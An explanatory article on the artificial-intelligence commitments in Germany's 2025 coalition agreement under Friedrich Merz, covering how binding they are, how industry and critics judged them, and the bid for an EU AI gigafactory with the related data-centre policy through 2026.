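# The AI commitments in Germany's 2025 coalition agreement under Friedrich Merz

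## What the agreement says about AI and how binding it is

Germany's 2025 coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* ("Responsibility for Germany"), contains commitments on artificial intelligence scattered through the text. It is the programme of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government, which consists of the Christian Democratic CDU, its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democratic SPD. In a coalition agreement, parties that want to govern together write down what they intend to do before they take office. On AI, the three parties set out to turn Germany into an "AI nation", expand computing power, use AI in many branches of the state and apply the EU's AI law with little bureaucracy. The edition on the SPD's website, *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), has 144 pages with numbered lines, so each promise can be cited by page and line. The three parties negotiated the wording,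 so it is not Merz's own.

### From the election to the chancellor's vote

Germany voted on 23 February 2025, seven months early, because the previous coalition under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz had collapsed in November 2024. The CDU and CSU came first but fell short of a majority, so they turned to Scholz's party, the SPD. On 8 March the three parties published the results of their exploratory talks, *Sondierungsergebnisse CDU SPD CSU* (2025). They considered these a good enough basis for a full agreement but acknowledged that they could not foresee every challenge.

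Sixteen working groups then negotiated the chapters. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, presupposes coalition talks but sets no rules for how to hold them (Weilandt and Kuhl 2025). The news service Table.Briefings published *AG 1* (2025), the draft from the group on home affairs and justice as it stood on the evening of 24 March. Its passage on police use of AI has the same wording as the final agreement. A neighbouring sentence, which would have obliged communications providers to decrypt messages in individual cases, was in square brackets, which usually mark an unsettled point. That sentence is missing from the corresponding passage of the final text.

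The party leaders presented the agreement on 9 April. The CSU's executive approved it the next day and a CDU party committee on 28 April. About 85 percent of the SPD members who voted on it also approved it. On 6 May the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected Merz chancellor.

### What the agreement can bind

*Koalitionsvereinbarungen* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, defined a coalition agreement as an understanding between parties about the government's future work. The service's *Koalitionsverhandlungen* (2009) reported that some jurists consider such an agreement a contract under constitutional law, while others think it is binding politically but not legally.

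The dispute makes little difference for members of parliament. The state parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate argued in *Koalitionsvereinbarungen und Auswirkungen auf Parlamente* (1996) that a coalition agreement cannot legally oblige members to vote for anything in it, because under Article 38 of the Basic Law they answer only to their conscience and take no instructions. Käpplinger says more bluntly in *Weiterbildung zwischen Kapiteln und Ministerien* (2025), a set of lecture slides on the 2025 agreement, that it is not a contract in the legal sense. Merz's own election showed that a coalition cannot count on all its members' votes. The coalition held 328 seats, but he received 310 votes in the first secret ballot, six fewer than he needed, and won only on the second.

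The political ties are much stronger. In the last chapter, the CDU, CSU and SPD commit to carrying out the agreement in government (lines 4487–4488). Their parliamentary groups are to vote together (4499–4500), and no partner may outvote another in cabinet (4522). When a ministry prepares a project of any political significance, the Chancellery checks whether it fits the agreement's aims, normally within five working days (4534–4536). A minister can therefore use an AI promise to claim support from colleagues in the three-party cabinet, but the promise gives companies and citizens no claim. The parties also cannot commit anyone outside the coalition, and several of the AI promises depend on EU institutions or the German states.

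The agreement also makes all its measures subject to available funding (1627). This rule appears in chapter 2.1, on the budget, among guidelines that the parties call binding on themselves (1624). The heading describes it as a general budget reservation "for the entire coalition agreement" (1617–1618). A minister who lacks the money can therefore drop a project without breaking the agreement. Anyone who wants an extra measure outside the agreed financial framework must, as a rule, find full and permanent savings in the same part of the budget (1631–1633).

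The clause matters most for expensive commitments such as computing centres, and computing is most of what the parties mean by an AI nation. It matters less for a new commission or a change in police law, which would cost the federal budget little.

### The general passages on AI

On the first page of the first chapter, CDU, CSU and SPD write that they want Germany to remain an industrial nation and become an "AI and founders' nation" (lines 87–88). Twenty lines later they state it outright: "We are establishing Germany as an AI nation" (*KI-Nation*, 107–108). *So will Schwarz-Rot die Wirtschaft stärken* (2025), a news roundup from the day of the presentation, quoted this sentence to sum up the AI plans. The parties come closest to defining the term when they write that being an AI nation "means massive investment" in cloud and AI infrastructure and in linking AI with robotics (108–109).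 The term thus describes an investment aim, and the parties attach no target for the number of firms using AI, for research output or for Germany's place among other countries.

The agreement also gives no figure for "massive". The omission may have been deliberate, since the next paragraph does give figures for a "Deutschlandfonds", an investment fund with at least €10 billion of federal money, which private capital and guarantees are to raise to at least €100 billion (113–116). That fund is meant to close gaps in growth and innovation finance generally, and the passage reserves none of it for AI.

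The reasoning is in Chapter 2.3, on digital policy. The parties want a "digitally sovereign" Germany, whose state and economy can act without depending on foreign technology suppliers, and they plan to achieve this partly by developing key technologies (2141–2142). These are the technologies the agreement prioritizes in funding and policy. AI comes first in the list, followed by quantum technology, robotics, information and communications technology, photonics, and micro- and nanoelectronics (2258–2260). The parties are counting on breakthroughs such as language models for particular industries (2263–2264), and they promise better access to data and high-performance computing (2264). They also plan to help small firms and start-ups, for example through AI regulatory sandboxes (*KI-Reallabore*), where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them (2265–2266). The same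 paragraph covers the EU AI Act, AI safety and liability (2268–2277).

In chapter 2.4 AI heads another list. The parties announce a Hightech Agenda, a federal programme for research and innovation with "clear goals and milestones" (2503–2505), though they leave the milestones for later. Its entry on AI has three parts (2509–2512):

- an "AI offensive" with a programme of 100,000 GPUs, the processors suited to parallel arithmetic on which developers train large models;
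- more and bigger high-performance computing centres for universities and research institutes;
- a network of leading AI centres, which the parties "want" to set up.

The parties give priority "in a first step" to six fields: AI, quantum technology, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. AI is listed first, but the parties do not rank the six or divide money among them. They also use the term key technology loosely. Only AI, quantum technology and microelectronics are on both lists, and elsewhere the parties apply the term to space travel (223) and cybersecurity products (2187–2188). AI's standing in the agreement comes more from how often it recurs than from being called a key technology.

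### AI in the other chapters

Outside these passages, the agreement mentions AI mostly as a tool, in single sentences spread across the policy fields. The last column of the table gives the ministry that covers each field and the party that leads that ministry.

| Field | What the parties intend | Lines | Ministry (party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | Automate and speed up procedures, "especially" with AI; include AI in the "Deutschland-Stack", a common set of IT components for the state | 1860–1862, 2160–2161, 2167–2168 | Digital affairs (CDU) |
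| Tax administration | Strengthen it with digital tools and AI | 1530 | Finance (SPD) |
| Courts | Make the use of AI possible | 2030–2031 | Justice (SPD) |
| Policing | Allow automated data analysis and later biometric matching against public internet data, also with AI | 2633–2637, 2850–2853 | Interior (CSU), justice (SPD) |
| Defence | Fund AI for the armed forces and bring it into service, along with uncrewed systems and others | 4179–4182 | Defence (SPD) |
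| Workplace | Set conditions under which employers and unions settle the challenges of AI together | 577–579, 583–584 | Labour (SPD) |
| Schools | Advance AI-supported learning systems | 2334–2335 | Education (CDU) |
| Health and care | Permit AI-assisted record-keeping | 3500–3501 | Health (CDU) |
| Copyright | Ensure fair pay for authors whose works go into generative AI | 2826–2827 | Justice (SPD) |

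The parties qualify some of these commitments much more carefully than others. In policing, CDU, CSU and SPD allow the analysis only for "certain purposes" and with regard to constitutional requirements, and they limit retrospective biometric identification to serious crimes under narrowly defined conditions (2851–2853). The entry on defence has no such conditions, even though it lists AI next to uncrewed systems capable of combat. The single sentence on the courts could cover anything from transcription to drafting judgments, and the parties do not specify which uses they mean. On the workplace, they write that using AI in a company "requires" training for staff and fair rules on data, but they do not promise either or specify who is to provide them (583–584).

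The parties also promised to begin a review of public tasks and spending in 2025, partly to find efficiency gains through digitalisation and greater use of AI (1637–1643). In the same chapter, they plan to cut posts in the federal administration by eight percent, except in the security authorities (1684–1686).

### Firm verbs, few figures

The verbs roughly indicate how firm each promise is. Käpplinger distinguishes what a coalition wants (*wollen*) from what it will do (*werden*), but the AI promises have more gradations. The firmest are in the plain present tense, as in "we bring" at least one of Europe's AI gigafactories to Germany (2193–2194), "we start" an AI offensive (2509) and "we set up" an expert commission on competition and AI (326–327). Next is "we will", which covers automating public administration and strengthening industrial AI through innovation-friendly regulation (167–169).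 "We want" is weaker and applies to the leading AI centres and record-keeping in hospitals. The parties use "we support" for sandboxes and AI safety, and "we work towards" for lighter burdens under the AI Act. The weakest is "we examine", used for liability rules (2275–2277), which a government can fulfil by looking into the matter without taking further action.

Verbs alone are a poor guide to how binding a promise is, however. The agreement states the goal of an AI nation twice, twenty lines apart, once as a wish and once as a firm intention, and the firmer version is no easier to test. Figures are a better guide, but the general AI passages contain only two: "at least one" gigafactory and 100,000 GPUs. No promise in those passages has a sum in euros or its own deadline. The only time limit is that of the whole agreement, which runs until the end of the parliamentary term (4487), normally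 in 2029. The parties are more specific about research spending as a whole, for which the research chapter gives both a figure and a date: at least 3.5 percent of economic output a year by 2030 (2587–2588).

The agreement places an expert commission on competition and AI in the economics ministry, so anyone can check later whether it exists. This is a modest test, because the parties did not require the commission to report, though they did require an annual report from a commission on economic dependence on China (297–300). The AI nation pledge is harder to check because it gives no sum or baseline. The government could claim to have delivered after almost any increase in spending on data centres, and a critic could just as fairly reply that the increase was not massive.

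### Who became responsible

The agreement divides the ministries among the parties (4553–4576) but does not explicitly assign AI to any ministry. The CDU received a new ministry for digitalisation and state modernisation, the first separate digital ministry at federal level, as the industry association KI Bundesverband noted in *Bekenntnis zu einem starken KI-Deutschland ist erfolgt* (2025). According to the technology blog Basic Thinking (2025), its remit was to include AI, data policy and digital infrastructure. Karsten Wildberger, until then head of the electronics retail group Ceconomy, took charge of it in May 2025. The ministry for research, technology and space went to the CSU, with Dorothee Bär as minister. She had been the federal government's commissioner for digital affairs from 2018 to 2021, and her new remit includes the Hightech Agenda.

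Both ministers had a claim to the gigafactory, the most expensive promise, because CDU, CSU and SPD mention it in the digital chapter, as a matter of attracting data centres (2193–2194), and again in the research chapter, as part of the GPU programme (2509–2510). Neither ministry is responsible for most of the uses in the table. The funding clause gives particular weight to the finance ministry, which has little to do with AI policy as such and went to the SPD and its leader, Lars Klingbeil.

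## How the coalition, industry and critics judged the commitments

Industry associations welcomed the AI plans in the coalition agreement but feared they would not be carried out. Critics saw the plans as a sign of naive faith in AI and a retreat from data protection. Merz has defended them mainly as economic policy, citing growth and Germany's dependence on American and Chinese technology.

### Merz's case for AI

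When the party leaders presented the agreement on 9 April 2025, Merz called it "a plan to move Germany forward again". LaPresse (2025) reported that he also described it as a signal to other EU countries that Germany would again have a government able to act, at a time when American tariffs were causing turbulence. Berlinboxx's *Koalitionsvertrag von Union und SPD steht* (2025) reported that Klingbeil promised the coalition would trust people and companies more.

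Merz spoke about trust in his first government declaration on 14 May (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 3. Sitzung*, 2025). Companies and their employees, he argued, deserved more freedom and support rather than more rules. He said the Federal Republic had never gone so long without growth, and blamed regulation, poor infrastructure, expensive energy and high taxes. He wanted to modernise the economy with technologies including AI. The coalition had agreed to invest up to €150 billion in infrastructure of all kinds during the parliamentary term, but Merz said most of the investment Germany needed would have to come from companies and capital markets.

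Merz was more specific in Heilbronn on 21 October 2025, at the ground-breaking for an AI innovation park with data centres, test facilities and room for 5,000 people. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), he argued that Germany has excellent basic research and a strong industrial base but does not yet connect them well enough. The park was meant to turn AI research into growth for the whole economy.

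Merz also told his audience in Heilbronn that the coalition agreement included the goal of a "leading" AI nation, but the parties wrote only "AI nation". The KI Bundesverband had also used "leading" on the day of the presentation, and CMS's *AI in the 2025 coalition agreement* went further with "Europe's leading AI nation". The word "leading" matters because outsiders can check whether a country leads others.

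Eight days later, in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland* (2025), Merz repeated a warning from the economist Philippe Aghion, one of that year's Nobel laureates, that Europe must not leave the technological future to the United States and China alone. Merz said other powers already exploit one-sided dependencies, so a country that falls behind in innovation endangers its security and freedom as well as its prosperity. He said Europe needs technological sovereignty, at least wherever it can achieve it.

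Merz sees Germany's best chance in the data of its medium-sized manufacturers. In at least three speeches, he has said that Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, told him at Davos that Germans did not know what a treasure they had in these data. When Merz told the story at the launch of the Hightech Agenda, he added that Nadella had advised Germans to talk a little less about data protection and a little more about data use. The argument is plausible, since machine builders hold production data that the makers of general chatbots lack. But Microsoft sells the cloud services that many companies would use to work with those data, so Nadella is an odd person to cite in support of a policy of depending less on American suppliers.

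In spring 2026, the emphasis moved to regulation. At the Hanover trade fair in April, Merz called for more regulatory freedom for industrial AI than for consumer uses to raise productivity, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). A month later, in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)* (2026), he stressed to the electrical and digital industry association that his government had pushed at EU level to largely exempt machines from the AI Act.

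Digital minister Karsten Wildberger told the Bundestag in March about a Munich founder whose AI makes production processes up to 20 percent more efficient (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, 2026). Her first customer was a company in the United States, which Wildberger attributed to a faster legal framework and simpler implementation there. One founder's experience cannot show how often companies lose business because of German rules. Merz did not estimate how much growth AI would bring when he spoke in Heilbronn, at the Hightech Agenda launch or to the ZVEI. His case rests on a judgement about Germany's strengths that industry largely shares.

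### What industry welcomed and what it missed

The KI Bundesverband, whose network includes more than 500 AI companies, especially praised the plans to strengthen AI infrastructure and to make the state an "anchor customer", meaning a large and dependable buyer of digital products. Its chairman, Jörg Bienert, wanted measures to follow quickly, and managing director Daniel Abbou said the association would judge the government by its promises. In a statement that day, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital association Bitkom, focused on the new digital ministry and called it a milestone (Bitkom, 2025). The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied-research organisation that stands to gain from higher research spending, welcomed central points of the agreement in its *Statement von Prof. Holger Hanselka zum Koalitionsvertrag* (2025).

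The associations became more cautious after reading the agreement more closely. In *So viel Digitalisierung steckt im Koalitionsvertrag* (2025), published one day after the presentation, Bitkom credited the parties with high ambition. It said that more AI computing power and a light application of the AI Act were necessary, but warned that the plans would remain declarations of intent unless the government added detail and money. Since every measure depended on available funding, Bitkom expected the government's priorities to decide the outcome.

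The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, assessed the agreement in *Koalitionsvertrag von Union und SPD* (2025). It counted the funding clause among the agreement's strengths, as a sign of fiscal discipline. It also called the 100,000-GPU programme, the computing centres and the planned AI centres central steps towards making Germany a leading place for innovation. Yet the funding clause puts these projects at risk. Before the new government took office, the association's *Empfehlungen für die neue Bundesregierung* had called for targeted investment in digital infrastructure for AI.

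*Evaluation of the German Coalition Agreement (KoaV)*, by the internet industry association eco, compares passages of the agreement with eco's earlier demands and marks each as "match" or "no match". Three of the five entries in its chapter on AI are matches: the application of the AI Act, computing capacity for smaller companies, and the market for data. The other two are data rules for transport and the wider vision for future technologies, which includes the Hightech Agenda. On the latter, eco approved of the research priorities but found no spending figures or planned budget. The AI Act entry counts as a match even though eco objected to much of the wording, because a match means only that the parties took up a demand.

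The complaint about missing sums is justified. In fairness, parties write a coalition agreement before they draw up a budget, and ministries fill in the details afterwards. Some of those details did follow. The cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda on 30 July 2025, and Merz told the ZVEI on 20 May 2026 that research minister Dorothee Bär had presented roadmaps for the key technologies that day. Companies that had asked for speed waited more than a year for the roadmaps.

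The associations also had a point about responsibilities. Bitkom wanted the chancellor to settle the digital ministry's powers and budget immediately after taking office. In mid-May, the Green member Jeanne Dillschneider was still asking the government whether data policy and cybersecurity would move to the new ministry, according to the Bundestag. Bitkom's criticism that the agreement does not mention AI's potential for health is inaccurate. The parties want to permit AI-assisted record-keeping, and they list healthcare among the fields in which they plan to turn AI into new business models.

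Some of industry's objections concerned protections for other people. eco opposed additional liability rules, which the parties had promised only to examine. It argued that existing law, including the revised EU Product Liability Directive, already covers damage caused by AI. On copyright, the parties had sided with authors, at least in principle, but eco argued that payment for works freely available on the internet was inappropriate and could hold back AI development in Germany.

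### The critics' case

Steiner's *Commentary on the coalition agreement*, published on the technology site heise, was much harsher and called the talk about AI "snake oil". He argued that the parties present AI as a remedy for a weak economy, staff shortages, slow administration and overstretched police. He called this technosolutionism, the belief that enough technology will solve existing problems. He also suspected a political motive behind new data centres, because politicians can celebrate each one three times, at the announcement, the ground-breaking and the opening.

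Steiner's list is accurate, since AI does appear in all these fields, but the parties do not rely on AI alone for administrative reform. The passages eco quotes show that they also plan to modernise the public registers, offer services through one central platform and give citizens digital identities. None of this needs AI, and much of it is the ordinary digitalisation that Steiner says he would welcome. In *Coalition agreement 2025*, Tobias Haar (2025), an IT lawyer who also wrote for heise, praised the agreement as the most precise digital reform programme of any federal government. Steiner thought the parties had promised little and so set a low bar. His view fits the AI commitments better than Haar's, because they contain few figures.

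Steiner's second criticism was that the coalition made only a general commitment to depend less on American suppliers. He argued that it should spend money on this and cut the billions that the federal administration pays for American standard software. Merz's allies, the CSU interior minister in Bavaria and his CDU colleague in Hesse, were relying on American software for data analysis, while the Netherlands was considering how to depend less on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

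The agreement contains somewhat more than that. For the Deutschland-Stack, the parties promise to check whether European providers already have suitable solutions and to exclude untrustworthy providers by law (from line 2156). They also tie police data analysis to digital sovereignty. But they set no target or date for reducing the use of American software. They want to strengthen sovereignty by giving priority to "private" IT companies, a category that includes American ones. The criticism is largely right on this point, and it weakens Merz's own argument, because dependence on American technology is one of his main reasons for promoting AI.

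Data protection is the third dispute. Steiner accused the parties of treating it as an obstacle to AI that should be dismantled. Hannes Federrath, a computer scientist at the University of Hamburg, listed the relevant plans in *Aspekte des Datenschutzes, der IT-Sicherheit und des Urheberrechts im Koalitionsvertrag* (2025) without commenting in such terms. They include simpler rules for small companies and volunteers, and a switch from consent to a right to object. The parties also want the EU to exempt low-risk processing, such as a tradesman's customer list, from its General Data Protection Regulation.

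"Dismantle" is too strong a word for exempting customer lists, but the passage eco quotes also includes all small and medium-sized companies among the exemptions the coalition would seek in Brussels. Taken literally, that would exempt most German companies, including AI start-ups that train their models on personal data. The coalition cannot decide this alone, since the regulation is EU law. In the same chapter, the parties promise to protect fundamental rights when data are used and shared, but they do not explain how that protection would work for an exempt company.

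Digital-rights groups worried most about the police. Haar reported that the editors of netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights, and the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, feared a "scary program for fundamental rights and freedoms". They saw new surveillance powers without a matching increase in judicial oversight and transparency. The coalition can point to the conditions it attached to police use of AI. These are real limits, but the reference to constitutional requirements adds little because the constitution already binds the government. The agreement's passages on these powers mention neither a judge's order nor a duty to inform the people concerned.

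The industry association eco sided with the critics on police AI. It demanded strict limits to prevent profiling and asked what the parties meant by "publicly accessible Internet data", against which the police are to compare faces and other biometric features.

The coalition's supporters disagreed about employees' rights. The parties promise to involve trade unions and civil society appropriately in implementing the AI Act. eco criticised this and also feared that mandatory involvement of works councils could undermine uniform rules for AI in companies. Such involvement matters more to employees because the parties do not guarantee them training or fair data rules.

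Christian Görke of the opposition Left Party mocked the Hightech Agenda when Merz announced it in his government declaration, calling out "Donnerwetter!" (roughly "Good heavens!"), as the Deutscher Bundestag recorded. In *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, published in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, Edinger (2026) attacked Merz's later push for deregulation as a promise to capital, with which Merz was trying to win over exhibitors at the Hanover fair.

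### Who delivers the computing power, and what lighter rules cost

Few of these commentators dispute that Germany could use more computing power, but they disagree about whether the state can deliver it. Steiner judged the state by its record, including the security gaps that the Chaos Computer Club had found in the electronic patient file. The industry associations had more confidence in the plans than in their financing. Merz's answer is that the state need not do the work alone. In Heilbronn he thanked the Schwarz Group, a retail company and co-founder of the innovation park, for its interest in building an AI gigafactory. In May 2026 he pointed to more than 100 companies that had pledged to invest over €800 billion in Germany over five years. That sum covers investment of every kind, and he did not say how much of it was for AI.

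Private funding would not settle who may use the computers either. eco wanted easy access for start-ups and smaller companies. The parties promise them better access in general terms, but in the entry on the GPU programme they mention only research institutes and universities as users.

The dispute over rules is about whether industrial AI is less risky than consumer AI. The distinction makes sense for a program that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, because it may not handle any personal data. But the exhibits Edinger described in Hanover also included assembly-line robots and AI agents that organise production, which affect the people who work with them. Manufacturers can reply that EU product-safety law still applies to their machines.

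Businesses were also divided over changing the AI Act. In 2025, eco warned that revising it could create legal uncertainty, a year before Merz presented the exemption for machines as a success. CMS saw a risk in overlapping EU and federal rules, and reported concerns that complex requirements would put medium-sized providers at a disadvantage. Simpler rules could therefore help companies without lowering protection if they removed duplication but kept the duties in place.

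Merz wants to go beyond that. He told the ZVEI that Germans should talk more about data security and less about data protection. Data protection, however, also limits what companies may do with the data they hold, while data security only keeps intruders out.

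## Computing power, data centres and the bid for an AI gigafactory

The agreement's general AI passages promise "at least one" gigafactory and a "100,000-GPU programme". These are largely the same project, since the agreement adds "AI-Gigafactory" in brackets after the programme's name. The number also matches the European Commission's plans. When the Commission first announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it wanted each to have about 100,000 AI chips. If Germany wins a site, the government can claim to have kept both promises, but the agreement contains no other project of that size to fall back on if the bid fails.

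The parties wrote "we bring" about the gigafactory, but an EU body chooses the sites. They have more control over their promises on ordinary data centres (lines 2194–2200). Electricity grid operators are to digitalise and disclose more about free connection capacity, so that developers can plan. The parties also promise to speed up construction, particularly in eastern Germany, and to make it easier for data centre operators to feed waste heat into district heating. They set no figures or dates for these promises, and states and municipalities, rather than the federal government, apply much of the planning law.

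### What a gigafactory is and who pays for it

The Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* on 9 April 2025, the day the party leaders presented the coalition agreement. It describes gigafactories as very large computing sites for developing and training the most complex AI models, with about 100,000 advanced processors each. That is roughly four times as many as in the biggest "AI factories", the smaller EU-backed centres that give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Germany has two AI factories, JAIF in Jülich and HammerHAI in Stuttgart. The Commission planned up to five gigafactories and wanted to mobilise €20 billion for them.

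By the time the bidding opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing undertaking, runs the competition in two size classes, as BÖRSE ONLINE reported:

| | Smaller class | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
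| Processor capacity required in phase two | 3 times that of Europe's strongest AI factory | 4 times |

The EU would pay €5 billion if all seven projects received the maximum grant. The programme includes up to €10 billion of public money, so the member states would have to provide about half. Private investors are to add at least €20 billion. The EU pays four-fifths of its grant only in the second phase, so the companies and their national governments bear most of the early risk.

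If the capacity rule takes as its yardstick the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the smaller class would require the equivalent of about 72,000 of those chips and the larger class 96,000. Germany could therefore win a gigafactory and still miss the coalition's 100,000-GPU mark. However, a count of processors is a poor measure of computing power because newer chips do more work each.

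### From a joint bid to rival bidders

In 2025 the Commission first asked for non-binding expressions of interest. It had received 76 by the June deadline, for 60 sites in 16 member states. German politicians and managers had hoped that the country's big technology companies would bid together, as a kind of "Deutschland AG". That plan failed, partly because SAP and Siemens were reluctant to join.

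In March 2026, the government still hoped for a strong consortium. The data-centre strategy it sent to parliament that month, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), promised to support at least one gigafactory as a public-private partnership led by a German data-centre operator. The government expected EuroHPC to choose the sites that summer, but the call only came out then, and several German bidders prepared to compete with one another as well as with the rest of Europe.

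The candidates include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland, whose interest Merz had welcomed in Heilbronn. The cloud provider Ionos teamed up with the construction group Hochtief. Smaller candidates included Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria, and in August the Düsseldorf cloud company Polarise (2026) announced that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. Competition may improve the bids, but it also divides among them the industrial customers that any of these sites would need.

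A week after the call opened, the research ministry raised federal funding for a gigafactory by about €200 million, to €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). This is also the most that the EU would pay towards a site in the larger class.

The tender set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026, with the selection to follow in early 2027, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Three days before the deadline, Telekom had still not made an investment decision, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* (2026), which covered the company's press conference. Chief executive Tim Höttges said that if Telekom built a gigafactory, it would prefer to do so in Bavaria, but that too many questions were open.

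His main objection was to the terms, which would require operators to keep 60 percent of capacity available for the public sector. Höttges said this would leave them with high costs for idle machines. He had originally understood the tender to provide for 30 to 35 percent utilisation, but that figure covered only the computing part of the project, and he put the real level at 10 to 15 percent at most. He complained that his company's investors could not finance that at the moment. His percentages need some caution because he was speaking as a potential bidder with an interest in better terms.

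The complaint nevertheless points to a tension in the German plan. In March the government described the gigafactory as mainly commercial, with a business model that has to support itself and serve European companies. Research and public administration were to use it "alongside" them. A site that reserves 60 percent of its capacity for public users does not fit that description well. It can cover its costs only if those users buy the computing time or someone compensates the operator for keeping it available. The coalition has promised to make the state an anchor customer for the digital economy, but the €1 billion is support for building a gigafactory and does not guarantee orders afterwards.

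On 4 December, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported, citing the business daily Handelsblatt, that the telecoms company Vodafone and Ionos were leaving Hochtief's consortium, a rival to Telekom. Hochtief can build a data centre, but Ionos was the partner that sells cloud services. At the start of December 2026, EuroHPC had not yet selected a site, and Telekom had publicly doubted the financing. Public declarations of interest do not show who submitted a bid.

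### What 100,000 GPUs would need

Telekom opened an AI centre in Munich's Tucherpark in February 2026, outside the gigafactory programme. Telekom and its supplier Nvidia had planned it for up to 10,000 GPUs, and the first stage cost about €1 billion. In November Telekom announced that it would double the number of high-performance chips and raise the centre's power to 20 megawatts, for just under €250 million more.

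For the power, take the DGX B200, an Nvidia server with eight chips of the type that Telekom uses in Munich. Nvidia gives its maximum draw as about 14.3 kilowatts. A total of 100,000 GPUs means 12,500 such servers, so

12,500 × 14.3 kW ≈ 179 MW.

This is about nine times the power of the enlarged Munich centre, excluding cooling. German data centres use an average of 1.43 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, which would bring the total to about 256 megawatts. A new site with modern liquid cooling should need less. This estimate is consistent with Höttges's expectation that a gigafactory could reach a three-digit number of megawatts, but not with EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reference to computing power "on a gigawatt scale", unless she meant the whole programme rather than one site.

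The cost is harder to estimate. Munich's first stage cost roughly €100,000 per GPU, including the building work, and at that price 100,000 GPUs would cost €10 billion. The expansion is far cheaper per chip because the site already exists. If doubling means about 20,000 GPUs in total, the average across both stages is €62,500 per GPU, or a little over €6 billion for 100,000. This lower figure is only a rough guide because Telekom has not disclosed how many chips it is adding.

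On these numbers, the federal €1 billion would cover between 10 and 16 percent of a 100,000-GPU site. Alone, it would buy roughly the equivalent of the Munich centre, either before or after the expansion. The maximum EU grant would bring public money to €2 billion, about a third of the lower cost estimate and a fifth of the higher one. The Commission assumes a public share of about a third for the programme as a whole. Private investors would have to provide at least €4 billion.

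### The data-centre strategy and the local business tax

The gigafactory is one of many measures in the digital ministry's data-centre strategy. Between 2025 and 2030, the government wants to double Germany's data-centre capacity from 2,980 megawatts of connected IT power. It wants to at least quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing, which starts at a little under 500 megawatts. These are the first measurable targets for the "massive investment" that the agreement left unspecified.

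The government's data centre targets for 2030 are less ambitious than they sound. The research institute Borderstep, whose estimates the government considers the most reliable, already expected capacity to reach 5,000 megawatts by 2030, with 40 percent of it suitable for AI and high-performance computing. That share is 2,000 megawatts, exactly the fourfold increase the government is aiming for, so it could meet its AI target without changing anything. Only the general target, just under 6,000 megawatts, exceeds the forecast, by about a fifth. The consultancy Deloitte counts every data centre that could run AI and arrives at 1,600 megawatts for 2025, more than three times Borderstep's baseline, so anyone who checks the AI target in 2030 will have to use the same definition as the baseline.

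Grid connections are the most pressing bottleneck in the strategy. Data centres compete for them with large heat pumps, factories switching to electricity and, above all, battery storage, for which developers have applied for hundreds of gigawatts on the transmission grid alone. At the end of 2025 the government changed the connection rules so that such requests would no longer block capacity for years. It also wants operators to use flexible contracts, under which a data centre accepts a limit on its consumption at first and can use more as the grid expands. The strategy is more cautious about waste heat than the coalition agreement is. Sites with a strong enough power line often have no heating network nearby, and operators who give heat away still owe tax on it, a problem the government intends to take up with the Commission.

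It planned to start all measures within twelve months, but any that cost the federal budget extra money are again subject to available funding.

Municipalities have their own reason to hesitate about data centres. They depend on the local business tax (*Gewerbesteuer*), and when a company has several sites, its tax base is divided among them according to the wages paid at each. A data centre takes up a lot of land and power but employs few people. If a company pays €100 million in wages and only €1 million of that at its data centre, the host town receives 1 percent of the tax base, however much the data centre earns. Wind farms, solar parks and energy storage already have a special formula for dividing the tax base.

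In March the government promised only to examine such a formula for data centres. On 2 July 2026 the coalition committee, in which the party leaders settle joint policy, went further and stated in the federal government's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* that a rule is needed and that data-centre projects must be attractive to the places that host them. It did not give the new formula or a date for it. A change would take revenue from the towns where data-centre operators employ most of their staff.

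In the same programme, the coalition wanted to launch a package for local electricity grids by the end of 2026 that would halve the time needed for grid projects. It also promised a central platform with data on free connection capacity, which would deliver the transparency announced in the coalition agreement. The partners guaranteed industrial plants a clear deadline for their grid connection. They mentioned data centres among those waiting for a connection, but named only industry in the guarantee.

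### Demand, electricity and Nvidia

The case for public support is that companies need computers to train and run AI before they will develop it in Germany, but investors will not build those computers until there are customers. A subsidised gigafactory could provide the computers first. When the strategy appeared, Germany had excellent publicly funded research computers but hardly any commercial AI capacity, and it relied heavily on American cloud companies.

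The Munich centre is the best evidence of demand. Nine months after it opened, Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member who runs its IT subsidiary T-Systems, said, "We are sold out." Siemens, Daimler Truck and the robotics company Agile Robots use the centre, and the German language model Soofi is being trained there. Abolhassan said that tests of new vehicle functions at Daimler Truck now take less than a day instead of seven days, and that prospective customers could fill six or seven more floors.

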